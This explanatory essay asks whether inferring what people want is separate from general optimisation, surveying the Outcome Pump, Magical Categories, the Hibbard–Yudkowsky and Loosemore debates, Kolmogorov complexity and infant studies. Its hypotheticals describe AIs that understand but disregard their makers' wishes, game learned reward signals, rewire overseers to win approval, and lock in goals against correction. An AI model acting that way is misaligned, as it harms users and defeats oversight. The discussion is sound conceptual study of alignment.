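# Is inferring what people want a separate problem from building a general optimiser?

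## The question, and the ideas needed to follow it

Desire inference means working out what a person wants from what they say, do or are like. People do it constantly, mostly without noticing, and often get it right. A general optimiser is a system that can steer outcomes towards a given goal across many different domains, such as planning a shipping route, designing a bridge or playing chess. Since at least 2007, people who study the risks of advanced AI have argued about how the two relate. Some expect a good enough optimiser to learn what people want the way it learns anything else, by looking at evidence. Others hold that evolution and upbringing give people a large stock of information about one another, and that a machine built to solve problems in general would start without it. Somebody would then have to supply that information, which might be a hard research problem in its own right.

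If AI learns what people want as it becomes more generally capable, the difficulty with powerful AI is mostly getting it to act on what it understands. If not, a machine could become extremely capable and still be bad at guessing what its users mean.

### The wrong mix of abilities

A 2012 post on the forum LessWrong, *How likely the AI that knows it's evil?*, offers a still-useful way to frame the problem. It starts from a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays shaped much of the early debate. In the story, a programmer builds an AI to make people happy and gives it 107 precautions to follow. The AI breaks up a man's marriage because it expects him to be happier afterwards. When he protests, the AI replies that it fully understands and knows how people would have wanted it programmed if they had foreseen the results, but that nobody programmed it to care.

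The post treats this as possible but not very likely. A programmer who could convey the idea of happiness and 107 precautions to a machine could presumably also have conveyed the command to rewrite itself the way we would have wanted, had we known what would happen. The post acknowledges a timing problem, since someone has to write the command before the machine can understand it. But the programmer in the story had evidently solved that problem for "happy". So the story requires a programmer who did nearly all of a very hard job and then made one stupid mistake.

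The writer worried more about an AI with "the wrong mix of abilities". Such a machine would be superhuman at defeating computer security, designing technology and planning wars, but worse than a human at understanding what humans want.

The post then considers how people follow each other's instructions. Someone who sincerely wants to do as they are told usually manages it without disaster, because people grasp intentions as well as literal words. Lawyers close loopholes in contracts mainly to guard against people who would rather not comply. The post argues that people often don't want to comply because evolution made them selfish and partial to their relatives, and that an AI need not share those traits. Its central question is therefore whether sincerity and a merely human skill at understanding people are enough for an agent with superhuman powers to follow commands safely. If so, there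 would be a route to safe AI even if the more ambitious command, about the AI rewriting itself, proved too hard to give.

The argument relies on the undefended assumption that programmers can make a machine sincere, which is at least as contentious as anything in it about understanding. It also leaves open when human skill at judging what people want is good enough. A friend who misjudges an order brings back the wrong drink, but an agent able to rebuild a city could make a misjudgement of the same size and leave the residents with a city they dislike. Human skill may also get worse as the situation gets stranger. *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, a later forum post, suggests that most people can agree on roughly what humans want, "at least in typical environments". A very powerful agent could easily produce atypical ones.

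### A request for coffee

Suppose a friend asks for a coffee. Whoever gets it knows much more about what she wants than she has said. She wants it hot and soon, from somewhere nearby, at an ordinary price. If the café is shut, she would probably accept tea. She also doesn't want anyone hurt in the process, though she wouldn't normally say so. Desire inference is working out these unstated wants. It draws on theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use these to predict their behaviour.

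Getting the coffee is a different problem. The machine may be broken, the street may be closed, or the shop may take only cash. A general optimiser, once given the goal, is good at finding a way around such obstacles, and it would be equally good at finding a way to another goal.

To give an optimiser this goal, someone has to write it as a reward function, a rule that scores each state or outcome by how much it is wanted. A reward function that ranks whole outcomes is often called a utility function. A crude one for this errand gives 1 if the friend is holding a cup of coffee and 0 otherwise. A better one might give 10 for a hot cup within five minutes, 4 for a lukewarm one after twenty, 0 for no coffee, and minus a million for a hot cup and an injured bystander. An optimiser using the crude version has no reason to avoid knocking over a toddler if going around would take longer. *It's really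 difficult to get AIs to be dishonest or evil*, a forum comment about newer language models, refers to a robot that pushes a child aside on its way to the coffee as a "classic story" from the older arguments.

The planner is the process, rational or not, that turns a person's desires into behaviour. Suppose the friend asks for her coffee at ten at night, having complained all week that she cannot sleep. Perhaps she values the coffee more than the sleep and is choosing sensibly, or perhaps she values the sleep more and is acting from habit. The same request fits both a reward function that favours coffee, paired with a good planner, and one that favours sleep, paired with a poor planner. People usually settle on one reading quickly. *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning* attributes this to an "empathy module" that is similar from person to person, and maintains that behaviour alone would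 not be enough to choose between the readings.

The friend may not know the answer herself. A presidential column of the Association for Psychological Science describes a writer who would rather be working but keeps scrolling through bad news, and raises the question of how a computer could work out what people really want when they don't know themselves. "What a person wants" can therefore mean what she asks for, what she would choose on reflection, or what would please her, and a machine could be good at predicting one of these and bad at another.

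Finding a reward function that fits a person's behaviour doesn't necessarily reveal what the person wants, because such a function can be trivial. A comment exchange on ChrisHallquist's post *Work harder on tabooing "Friendly AI"* (2012) gives an example. Timtyler maintained that a utility function can express the actions of any agent whose behaviour a computer could calculate. Manfred replied with a machine that moves from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A. No fixed ranking of the three states fits, because B would have to rank above A, C above B, and A above C. Timtyler produced a function anyway by making the scores depend on the machine's current state, so that the next state in the cycle always scores 1 and the others 0.

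The trick works, but it would also work for a thermostat or a falling rock, so it is a poor account of wanting. A function that can fit any behaviour adds nothing to a record of the behaviour. Manfred also objected that such functions are enormous, with one number for every possible history of the universe. timtyler answered that a compact version need be only slightly longer than the shortest description of the agent. They were now arguing about the length of descriptions, which can be measured exactly in mathematics.

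### Measuring information by the shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. *Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal Probability* (Vitányi, 2012) gives essentially this informal definition. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program can print it, but a string without any pattern has high complexity because the program has to contain the string itself.

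Conditional complexity, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when the program has y to work from. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal* (2025) states it formally, with the letter C where K stands here:

K(x|y) = min{ |p| : U(p, y) = x }

U is the machine or programming language, p is a program and |p| is its length. The formula gives the length of the shortest program that turns y into x.

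A string x of 10,000 random decimal digits carries about 33,219 bits, at about 3.32 bits per digit. The shortest program that produces x is almost certainly about as long as one that lists its digits, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Fewer than one such string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than 33,219 bits. So K(x) is about 33,000 bits.

If the program can also read a book of a million random digits in which this string appears, it no longer has to contain the string. It needs only the starting position (20 bits are enough to pick out any of a million positions), the number of digits to copy (another 14 bits), and a short fixed instruction to do the copying. K(x|y) is then perhaps a few hundred bits, so the book removes nearly all of the string's description length. A different book of random digits of the same length would not shorten the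 description.

The choice of programming language changes these figures a little. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal* suggests that switching between reasonable languages would change them by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, so the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* is well defined for practical purposes. A claim that some human ability holds a hundred thousand bits would therefore mean something, but a claim of fifty bits would mean very little, because the choice of language could change the figure by more than that.

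Let x be the human ability to infer desires and let y be a general optimiser. K(x|y) then measures how much more information someone who already has the optimiser would need to specify that ability. The amount depends on what y includes. If y also contains a library of human conversation, there may be far less left to specify. People who disagree about the amount are sometimes just including different things in y.

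The measure has two weaknesses here. First, nobody can calculate K in general. Finding a program shows that K is no larger than that program's length, but there is no general method for proving that no shorter program exists. Second, K measures a program's length and ignores its running time. Given the product of two enormous primes, a very short program can recover the primes by trying every possible divisor, so the conditional complexity is tiny, but the program could take billions of years to finish. A small K(x|y) would therefore show that little needs to be added to the optimiser, but not that anyone could find the addition or run it in a practical amount of time.

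### Four questions in one

With these terms in hand, the original question comes apart into four:

1. How much information does the human ability hold?
2. Does a general optimiser acquire the ability unaided?
3. Can anyone get the ability out of the system in a usable form?
4. Does the ability govern what the system does?

The amount of information in people's wants is easily confused with the amount needed to infer them. *Fake Utility Functions*, an essay from the older debate, argues that nobody should expect to compress human morality into a simple utility function, any more than to squeeze a large computer file into ten bits. That claim is about what people value. The ability to discover what they value could require much less information, just as a child can be able to learn words without already knowing them. It could also require a lot, if people recognise each other's wants mainly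 by already sharing most of them. Knowing that human values are complex does not settle which of these is true.

Whether an optimiser learns to infer what people want unaided depends partly on what "unaided" rules out. A system that has only played chess against itself has had no chance to learn what people like, but one that has read many novels has had plenty, even if no one set out to teach it. There is also some reason to doubt that a real system would have the mix of abilities described in the 2012 post. Planning a war involves predicting what the enemy wants, and many computer break-ins begin by fooling an employee, so a machine that excelled at both would need some understanding of people. That understanding might be narrow, though, and help it predict generals and fool employees without being much use for knowing what would make a decent life.

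Even if a system can infer what people want, expressing that ability in a usable form is a further task. A tactful friend can bring the right coffee for years and be unable to write down the rules. Value specification is the task of producing an explicit function that scores outcomes as people would. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, are among those who think human values are too complex for this to be easy. Value learning is any method by which a machine gets its measure of what people want from data instead of hand-written rules. Values that are hard to write down as rules are not necessarily hard to learn from data. However, accurate prediction does not guarantee a usable score, because a system could predict people very well without containing any part that an engineer could identify as the measure of how much they would like an outcome.

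Knowing what people want is also different from acting on their behalf, since a con artist can read people well and use that knowledge against them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit on what it ultimately aims for, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. If so, even perfect knowledge of what people want would not give a machine the goal of satisfying them. *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* proposes that human kindness likewise combines a simulation of what the other person would prefer with an extra component that makes the outcome valuable to the person doing the simulating. *Thou Art Godshatter* describes a similar separation in evolution, where brains that could reason across domains arrived late and were used to satisfy cravings that already existed.

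Yudkowsky makes the same distinction in a preface he added to his essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. He says the complexity of human values matters for the goals someone would have to give a machine. He rejects some readers' interpretation of the essay as evidence that he once expected superintelligent machines to have trouble understanding or predicting those values.

Answering any one of these questions leaves the others open. The human ability might contain an immense amount of information, and a machine might still learn all of it from ordinary text. Or the ability might be quite compact, but nobody can find it. The AI in Yudkowsky's story has fully acquired the ability, but this doesn't help the man.

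### What "separate" can mean

The word "separate" is ambiguous. It can mean a separate skill, so that a system could be excellent at optimising and poor at inferring what people want, or the reverse. The fear in the 2012 post rests on this sense, and we can test it by looking for systems that do one well and the other badly.

A separate problem can also mean one that needs separate data. Someone who reads English well can learn French with the same abilities, but only with exposure to some French. Inferring desires could be similar, in that the same learning method that masters physics would also learn what people want if someone gave it evidence about people. How separate the problem looks would then depend on how easy that evidence is to get.

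"Separate problem" can also mean a separate engineering step. The system already predicts what people want, but its developers still have to do something more before those predictions steer its behaviour. Someone can accept this and still deny that reading people is a distinct skill, so two people can give opposite answers to "is it a separate problem?" while expecting the system to work in the same way.

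## The original arguments for and against a separate problem

Most of the arguments on this question were made between 2001 and 2014, when nobody had a general-purpose AI to test, so people reasoned about imagined machines, usually ones whose goals a programmer had written by hand. Only some of the arguments depend on the goals being hand-written.

### The Outcome Pump

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome happens. The user can set a different chance of a reset for each outcome. If heads triggers a reset 99% of the time and tails only 1% of the time, a fair coin will come up tails by 99 to 1. The device has no mind and takes no instructions in English. It only optimises, by making some futures likelier than others.

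The user is in a wheelchair, and his mother is inside a burning building. He shows the device her photograph and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body far from the centre. The device also has a Regret Button and steers away from futures in which the user presses it, but a burning beam crushes him before he can.

If the user rules out explosions, his mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Muehlhauser continues the story in *Värderingar är komplexa och sköra* (written in English despite its Swedish title). After a dozen more attempts, the user asks for his mother to be sitting unharmed in the chair beside him within ten minutes. Thirteen firemen rush into the house. One brings her out, and the other twelve die or suffer crippling injuries.

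The argument runs:

1. A powerful optimiser can reach its target by far more routes than the person asking can picture.
2. A wish rules out only the outcomes that its wording covers.
3. Nobody can tell in advance which of their values they will need in order to judge the route it takes.
4. So a wish is safe only if it includes everything the person would use to judge outcomes.

Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". He grants that a finite message could describe every judgement a person would make, but he expects it to be long. When the case came up, the user's brain produced the judgement about sparing firemen, which it had not already stored as a sentence. The device would therefore need whatever produces such judgements, not just a longer list of them.

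This is convincing about lists of prohibitions but less so about short wishes, because a short wish can refer to something large. "Do what I should wish for" is useless to the Outcome Pump, which has nothing for the words to refer to. A machine that already had a good model of its user might need only a pointer to that model, so the conditional complexity of the wish, given the model, could be small. Yudkowsky allows that a genie which shared all of the user's criteria could safely take this wish. We can't tell from the story whether an optimiser would come to have such a model, since he designed the device without one. In the 2024 preface he says that he would have used an AI as the central example if he had meant to show what AIs can't do.

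### The bicycle errand

Muehlhauser's essay opens with a story that does concern understanding. His friend Niel asked a virtual assistant, a woman in India, to find him a bike he could buy that day. She sent a list of bikes for sale all over the world. He said the bike had to be in Oxford, and she sent a long list of mostly expensive ones. He asked for a cheap one and got children's bikes. He asked for a cheap one that would fit a man and got bikes in need of repair.

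Muehlhauser argues that requests usually go better than this because people share an evolved psychology, which fills in whatever the speaker leaves out. He thinks a machine that did not evolve with us would lack this common sense, so we would have to tell it everything, even that a cake recipe excludes squid, gamma radiation and Toyotas.

The example works against the argument, because the assistant was human, with an evolved human psychology, and still sent the children's bikes. Perhaps she lacked local knowledge, time, or interest in the job.

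A machine could also know what people are like without having evolved with them. Astronomers know a good deal about stars without having evolved alongside them, and a machine could learn that cakes don't contain Toyotas by reading cake recipes. Muehlhauser needs the further premise that a learner can't work out what people are like from evidence alone unless it starts with something like a human mind. That may be true, but the bicycle story doesn't support it.

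### Smiles and the number of possible concepts

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed building simple machines that would learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values. *Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008) used this proposal to show what can go wrong when a machine learns a value from examples.

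Suppose a machine is trained on pictures of three smiles, marked as positive, and of frowns, cats, a boat and a car, marked as negative. It grows into a superintelligence and encounters a fourth human smile, more cats, a galaxy and two smiley faces the size of molecules. Two rules fit every training picture, but one counts only the new human smile as positive, while the other also counts the molecular smiley faces.

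An enormous number of rules can fit the same labelled examples. There are 16 possible pictures of two by two pixels in which each pixel is black or white. If a concept is any rule for sorting those pictures into "yes" and "no", there are 2^16 = 65,536 concepts. Once someone has labelled ten of the pictures, 2^6 = 64 concepts still fit. For each of the six unlabelled pictures, 32 of those concepts give "yes" and 32 give "no", so the labels alone don't help to classify any of them. Yudkowsky calculates the number of concepts for black-and-white pictures 256 pixels on a side. There are 2^65,536 such pictures, a number with 19,729 digits, and the number of concepts is 2 raised to that number.

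A learner therefore needs a built-in tendency, called an inductive bias, to favour some concepts over others that fit the data equally well. A machine's inductive bias may differ from ours.

The arithmetic is right, but it applies equally to recognising a cat, which both machines and children can learn to do, so it doesn't show that machines can't learn what people want. Yudkowsky needs a further claim, and he makes one. He says the concepts people use for what they value are especially hard to learn this way, because their boundaries depend on many other values. He argues that photographs of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether it is murder to switch off life support for a patient who still breathes but has lost much of her brain. Nobody in ancient Greece faced that question, so the considerations relevant to it did not influence the labels.

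This is a much better argument, but it also applies to people, since a person who had seen only those photographs wouldn't know the answer either. People dealt with life support by arguing about it, and a machine that had read those arguments would have evidence that the photographs don't provide. When nobody has yet considered a case, neither people nor data sets have a ready answer. Yudkowsky himself expects that we would need full moral arguments to settle most such cases. The machine would have to extrapolate as people would, and we can't tell how much extra information that takes by counting concepts.

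Hibbard's 2001 proposal would have failed even if the machine had a perfect concept of a smile. Yudkowsky points out that a machine whose goal was to produce human smiles, and which recognised them exactly as Hibbard would, could wire people's faces into permanent smiles.

### Hibbard's reply

Hibbard had answered an earlier version of this criticism in June 2006, when Yudkowsky was circulating a draft chapter that described the possibility of a galaxy covered in tiny smiley faces. They argued on several public email lists under the subject line *Re: Two draft papers*. Hibbard first claimed that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a system that recognised human expressions more accurately than any person, and that a smiley face would certainly not fool it. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) argued that Yudkowsky contradicted himself by describing a machine intelligent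 enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley face from a human face.

Yudkowsky (2006) replied that the AI is the code, so nobody gives it the code to look over and hand back if the code does the wrong thing. In a later email, Yudkowsky (2006) separated two abilities that Hibbard had treated as one. A program can tell two pictures apart from their pixels alone, but to sort them as a particular person would like, it needs information about that person that the pixels don't contain.

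Yudkowsky illustrated this with an old story about the US Army. Researchers train a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, and it correctly classifies 100 photographs that were not used in training. In the Pentagon's own tests it does no better than chance. The photographers had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, and the network had learned to detect clouds. Yudkowsky says that a network the size of a planet would have done the same with those photographs. The researchers would also have thought the result stupid if they had wanted a cloud detector and got a tank detector. Yudkowsky later added that he could find no first-hand report and that the story may be apocryphal, although engineers do have to guard against failures of this type.

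Hibbard (2006) answered that people constantly rely on agreeing with one another about categories, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to agree with them too if it were rewarded for agreeing.

Hibbard was right that a machine able to take over a galaxy could surely learn what people count as a face. But the contradiction disappears if one part of the machine assigns the score and another does the thinking, as in the 2001 design. In that design, simple machines learn to recognise happiness, engineers freeze the result, and a far cleverer machine then works to score highly by it. The cleverer machine can distinguish a smiley face from a person and still get a high score for making smiley faces.

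Hibbard (2006) rejected the hard-wired recognition he had earlier defended and wanted the machine to keep relearning what people and happiness are, using human agreement as its guide. This deals with the problem of a recogniser that never improves. Yudkowsky thought the trouble would remain in another form, because a machine that earns reward for agreement could mass-produce things that resemble people saying yes. Hibbard's claim also depends on somebody building a reward for agreeing with people that a clever machine cannot collect in some other way.

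Six years later, *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012) showed little dispute over whether a machine could understand human values. Hibbard argued that human values are part of the world, so an accurate model of the world includes them, and that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity is intelligent enough to learn them. Muehlhauser generally agreed, but replied that "capability does not imply motivation". He compared getting the first superintelligence to learn and maximise human values to making the first atomic bomb explode in the shape of an elephant.

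Hibbard's optimism drew on the history of language software. Linguists had spent generations writing rules of language, but programs that relied on those rules worked less well than programs that learned statistically from real usage. He expected the same to be true of values. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) likewise argues that no set of rules can adequately describe human values and that machines should learn them statistically. He turned out to be right about language, which is some reason to expect machines to learn about values from data, but it does not answer Muehlhauser's point about motivation.

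### Why understanding might come too late

If a superintelligence would understand what people want, why not simply instruct it to do what they mean? In 2013, defenders of a separate problem gave an answer that depends on the order in which things happen. The older literature often assumed a seed AI, a first program that improves itself into a far more capable one. The argument is then:

1. Programmers have to give the seed AI its goal at the start, before it understands people well.
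2. The seed AI rewrites itself in whatever way serves that goal, so the goal survives the rewriting.
3. By the time the machine understands what its programmers meant, it has no reason to swap its goal for theirs, and they can no longer make it do so.
4. So the programmers have to solve the problem of what it should want before they can draw on its understanding.

This was the reply to Hibbard. His superintelligence would recognise happiness very well, but only after somebody had set its goal. Telling the seed to become good once it is clever enough runs into the timing problem acknowledged in the 2012 post about Yudkowsky's story. The programmers would need to give the seed some test of goodness to aim at, and if the test were slightly wrong, the seed would pursue something other than goodness.

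The programmers might take one of three routes. They could solve the problem of meaning in general, so that the seed understands instructions, and then tell it to satisfy people's preferences. They could solve the problem of preference in general and write a program that works out what people want and provides it. Or they could work out human preferences themselves and write them in directly.

Starting with meaning would let one solution cover every instruction, unless meaning turns out to be thousands of unrelated problems. Understanding what a speaker means also often requires knowing what she wants, as with the friend who asked for coffee, so this approach might still involve solving the preference problem. And a machine that understands an instruction still has to choose how to carry it out, which is the step where the Outcome Pump failed.

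The same defenders gave three reasons to expect general capability to arrive first. First, far more people were working on it. Second, capability is useful for almost any goal, so even developers with no interest in safety want more of it, while a concern for human values is useful for very few goals. Third, engineers can approach capability in steps. A program slightly better than people at improving AI can make a better one, and tests show whether the improvement worked. They saw no comparable process for correcting values that were only partly right.

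Funders could change the number of researchers, but the point about steps is more fundamental. Code can be checked by running it, but the main check on a moral judgement is what people think of it, and a clever machine might fool them. Human opinion is still evidence, and a machine could improve by using it. The defenders also claimed that a half-good machine editing its own values would be at least as likely to get worse as to get better, but they gave little argument for this.

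How fast the machine improves matters more than any of these points. The order-of-construction argument holds only if the programmers lose control of the machine before it understands them. If a system spent years at roughly human level while its developers could still retrain it, they could use its understanding to correct its goals. Some readers suggested at the time that developers might give a machine roughly the goal of doing what its users intend, prevent it from improving itself too fast, and then use it to help solve the rest of the problem.

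### Whether a confused machine could be dangerous

Richard Loosemore thought the whole scenario incoherent. A machine that could read "maximise human pleasure" as an order to put everybody on a dopamine drip would, on his view, be too confused about the world to become powerful in the first place. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, gives the fuller case:

1. A superintelligence would know that its own reasoning can go wrong, including the reasoning that leads from its goal to a plan.
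2. If the plan horrified the people who gave it the goal, it would have strong evidence that something had gone wrong.
3. To go ahead regardless, it would have to treat its conclusions as beyond error, which contradicts what it knows about itself.
4. So the scenario describes a machine with a flagrant inconsistency at its core, and we can dismiss it.

Loosemore calls the assumption he is attacking the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". A commenter in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* replied that the scenario doesn't need this assumption, because a machine could accept that any of its beliefs might be wrong and still have no way of deciding that its goal was mistaken. Suppose the goal is to make people's brain chemistry resemble, as closely as possible, a state extracted from training data. The programmers' protests are evidence that they dislike the drip, which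 the machine may already know, but not that the drip will fail to produce the chemistry. The 2013 defenders likewise held that the machine would understand its makers perfectly well, but that nothing in its goal would make their wishes matter.

Whether Loosemore is right depends on how the goal refers to people. He is right if the goal is to do whatever the programmers meant, because their protests are then direct evidence of whether the plan achieves it, but wrong if the goal is a physical target such as a brain state.

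Loosemore also makes a good point about checking with the programmers. Yudkowsky had warned that a machine built to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains until they approved. Loosemore asks why a machine that has to consult its programmers before acting would rewire them first. A rule requiring consultation does forbid the rewiring that a satisfaction score would reward. But the programmers would still have to get that rule into the machine, in a form that also covered subtler ways of influencing their answer.

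Loosemore blames the scenarios on a picture of AI as a logic engine with an explicit statement of its goal. He prefers designs in which a great many weak constraints together determine what the system does, as he believes they do in the brain. He says that about seven billion people are working examples of this kind of intelligence, and that there are no working examples of the logic engine kind. But people aren't an especially reassuring example, because they often know that others object to what they are doing and carry on.

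A ten-step argument from the 2013 debate reached a similar conclusion on engineering grounds. Its first half is about capability. Very few possible machines would improve themselves to a superhuman level, and designed systems don't hit such small targets by accident. The makers of such a machine must therefore have intended it to outsmart people and succeeded in encoding that intention. To take over the world, the machine would then have to hit many more small targets.

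The second half applies this to the machine's purpose, which will also come from human designers. A machine that uses its intelligence on everything is easier to build than one that uses it selectively, so the machine would also use it to work out what its designers wanted. It would be confused about that only if somebody had made it so. Nearly all dangerous AIs would therefore be the deliberate work of malicious people.

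Defenders of a separate problem answered that meeting one difficult design goal doesn't guarantee meeting another. "Working as intended" covers many separate properties, and a car with faulty brakes can have an excellent engine. A slight error in the goal might also do far more damage to people's interests than to the machine's competence. And a machine that works out what its designers wanted need not act on it.

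The critic then argued that each generation of software understands and does what people mean better than the last, and asked when this trend would produce software that was superb at understanding and catastrophic at doing. Defenders replied that no software yet cared what its users meant, so there was no trend in caring to extend. This reply doesn't fully answer the critic, who was describing what software did, which had been improving. But the critic conceded that a sudden jump from narrow tools to a self-improving seed AI would settle the matter in the defenders' favour. The two sides disagreed about whether such a jump was possible.

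### Restating the arguments for trained systems

Several of these arguments need new premises because developers now train AI systems on data instead of writing out the systems' goals line by line. The Outcome Pump argument assumes that a wish rules out only what its wording covers. A score learned from human judgements also covers cases that nobody listed, though some of them badly. The restated argument is that a strong optimiser will find the cases the score covers badly, and only experiments can show how often that happens.

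The order-of-construction argument assumes that a seed AI receives its goal while it still understands little. Language models learned a great deal about people from text before developers trained them to behave as assistants. This reversed order contributed to the dispute from 2023 to 2025 over whether the older arguments had failed. The argument applies to language models only if training fixes their goals too early, or in a form that their later understanding does not correct.

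*Magical Categories* needs the least revision, because it was already about learning from labelled examples. Hibbard's frozen recogniser closely resembles a reward model, a network that developers train on human or AI judgements to score another system's outputs. The bicycle argument doesn't assume a hand-written goal either, but it assumes a machine that has never studied people, so it applies at most to systems trained without human data.

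The dispute over infallibility is harder to apply to trained networks. The reply to Loosemore assumed that the machine keeps its goal separate from its beliefs and checks its plans against that goal. A trained network may have no such goal. The ten-step argument has a similar problem because it assumes that designers encode their intentions directly. Both sides would first have to find out what, if anything, a trained system is trying to achieve.

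## How people work out what others want, and how often they are right

Muehlhauser's bicycle argument assumed that people understand one another because they share an evolved psychology. Psychologists have tested such claims for decades, studying babies who can't yet talk and couples who have been together for forty years. If children learn to understand others by watching and talking to people, a machine might learn from similar evidence, but if the ability is mostly inborn, a machine can't pick it up the way a child seems to. People's accuracy matters too, because human skill is the usual standard for judging whether a machine understands people well enough.

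### Simulation and theory

According to simulation theory, whose best-known defenders include the philosopher Alvin Goldman, people use their own minds as models of other minds. Suppose a woman wonders whether her friend will still want coffee when the only open café is twenty minutes away:

1. She imagines being the friend, tired and facing that walk.
2. She lets her own decision-making run on the imagined situation, without acting on the result.
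3. It produces a choice, perhaps to settle for tea.
4. She attributes that choice to the friend.

Someone working out what another person wants doesn't need to know how people make decisions, because her own brain already makes them. This method could therefore require very few additional bits of information for a human, though not for a machine.

The rival account, which psychologists call the theory theory, has her reason about the friend much as she might reason about the weather:

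1. She has general rules about minds, such as that people avoid effort unless the reward is worth it, and that they accept close substitutes.
2. She adds what she knows about the friend, who is tired and also likes tea.
3. She works out what someone like that would choose.

Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist, holds that children build such rules much as scientists build theories, and revise them when the evidence contradicts them. Other psychologists think children are born with some of the rules.

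These accounts predict different mistakes. A simulator has to replace her own wants with the other person's before she runs the decision, and wherever she fails to, she will project her own. If she hates milk, she'll bring her friend's coffee black. Her errors should follow her own tastes and get worse the more the friend differs from her. Someone who reasons from rules should go wrong where the rules are wrong, so people who share a rule should make the same mistake whatever their own tastes. People also have quirks that few could describe, such as demanding more money to give up a mug than they would have paid to buy it. A good simulator should predict these because her own mind has them too, while someone who reasons from rules will miss any she has never noticed.

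Projection is very common, but it is weaker evidence for simulation than it seems. Wang and Leslie (2016) argue that both preschoolers and adults start by attributing their own beliefs to other people. A rule-based system could easily have the same default, because "others see things as I do" is a rule that usually works well. Most people probably use both simulation and rules, and it is rarely possible to tell from an everyday judgement which one produced it.

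### What infants expect of other people

Babies can't answer questions, so researchers often measure how long a baby looks at something. A baby who has seen the same event many times gets bored, and then tends to look longer at something she didn't expect.

Amanda Woodward used this method in 1998, in experiments that *Three-Year-Olds' Understanding of Desire Reports Is Robust to Conflict* treats as early tests of how children represent desires. Infants watched an actor repeatedly reach for one of two toys that sat side by side. Woodward then switched the toys' positions. In some tests the actor reached along a new path to the same toy, and in others she made the same arm movement as before and grasped the other toy. Nine-month-olds and six-month-olds looked longer when she grasped the other toy, and five-month-olds showed a weaker version of this pattern. Infants did not show the pattern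 when an inanimate object, rather than a hand, touched or grasped the toy.

Infants seem to register which object a person is trying to get, and not only how her arm moves. But they could do this without any idea of wanting if they had noticed that hands tend to return to the same objects.

The expectation might come from simulation. If so, infants should best understand the actions they can perform themselves, and some evidence fits this. *Shifting goals* describes findings that infants' own goal-directed actions seem to inform how they interpret other people's. Liu (2021) reports that three-month-olds, who can't yet reach for things, are unsure whether a reach is an intentional action. They do better after practice with "sticky mittens", which let them pick up toys they couldn't otherwise grasp.

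But Woo (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, found that infants can also work out the goals of reaches they cannot yet make. First-hand experience therefore appears to help without being necessary, which fits poorly with both a simple version of simulation and the view that goal-reading needs no experience.

Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) studied something closer to desire inference in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*. Adults who see a man cross a city for one restaurant, but not cross the road for another, conclude that he prefers the first. The experiments tested whether babies reason this way too.

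In the first, 24 ten-month-olds watched a cartoon character with two possible companions. The character jumped a low barrier but refused a medium one to reach one companion, and jumped a medium barrier but refused a high one to reach the other. It accepted once and refused once for each companion, so an infant who only counted visits would have no reason to expect a favourite. Then both companions appeared on level ground, equally far away. Infants looked for 28.4 seconds on average when the character went to the companion it had made less effort for, and for 21.8 seconds when it went to the other.

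The babies might have learned only that characters go further, or higher, for things they like, so the second experiment replaced the barriers with ramps of different steepness, and the third, with 32 infants, used gaps of different widths. The results were in the same direction. Across all 80 infants, the averages were 27.0 and 21.6 seconds.

The five-second difference is an average over babies who varied a great deal, so it doesn't show that each one made the inference. But the experiments used three kinds of obstacle, which makes the result hard to explain by any single visible feature, and the researchers specified each experiment's design and sample size in advance. The simplest explanation is that ten-month-olds expect people to work harder for what they value more. Liu and colleagues leave open where this expectation comes from. Ten-month-olds can't leap over walls, but they have lifted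 their arms against gravity and watched adults for most of a year. The experiments covered only physical effort, but a follow-up, *Dangerous Ground*, reports that one-year-olds are also sensitive to danger in other agents' plans.

### Crackers and broccoli

Repacholi and Gopnik (1997), in *Early Reasoning About Desires*, tested whether babies recognise that somebody else's tastes differ from their own, which none of the babies described so far had to do. They gave 14- and 18-month-olds a bowl of Goldfish crackers and a bowl of raw broccoli, and over 90% of the children preferred the crackers. The experimenter then tasted both foods. For half the children she showed delight at the crackers and disgust at the broccoli, and for the other half she did the reverse. She then put her hand midway between the bowls and asked, "Can you give me some?"

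Of the 18-month-olds who gave the experimenter any food, 73% gave her the one she had liked. They were right nearly as often when she had liked the broccoli (69%) as when she had liked the crackers (76%). The 14-month-olds mostly gave her crackers whichever food she had liked. When she had liked the broccoli, 87% of those who responded still gave her crackers.

This is the standard evidence that, at about a year and a half, children stop assuming everyone wants what they want. Short accounts often leave out a weakness in the data on 14-month-olds. About two thirds of them gave the experimenter nothing, and they refused most often when her tastes clashed with theirs. The 87% comes from only eight children, seven of whom offered a cracker. The evidence for a change among the older children is stronger, though the numbers are still small. When the experimenter wanted broccoli, the younger half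 of the 18-month-old group made errors 50% of the time and the older half 8%.

Repacholi and Gopnik also considered whether the older children had just remembered which food made the woman smile and wanted to see her smile again. They pointed out that the younger children could have done this too, and that the disgusted face amused the children more. Neither reply is decisive, but together they make this explanation less likely.

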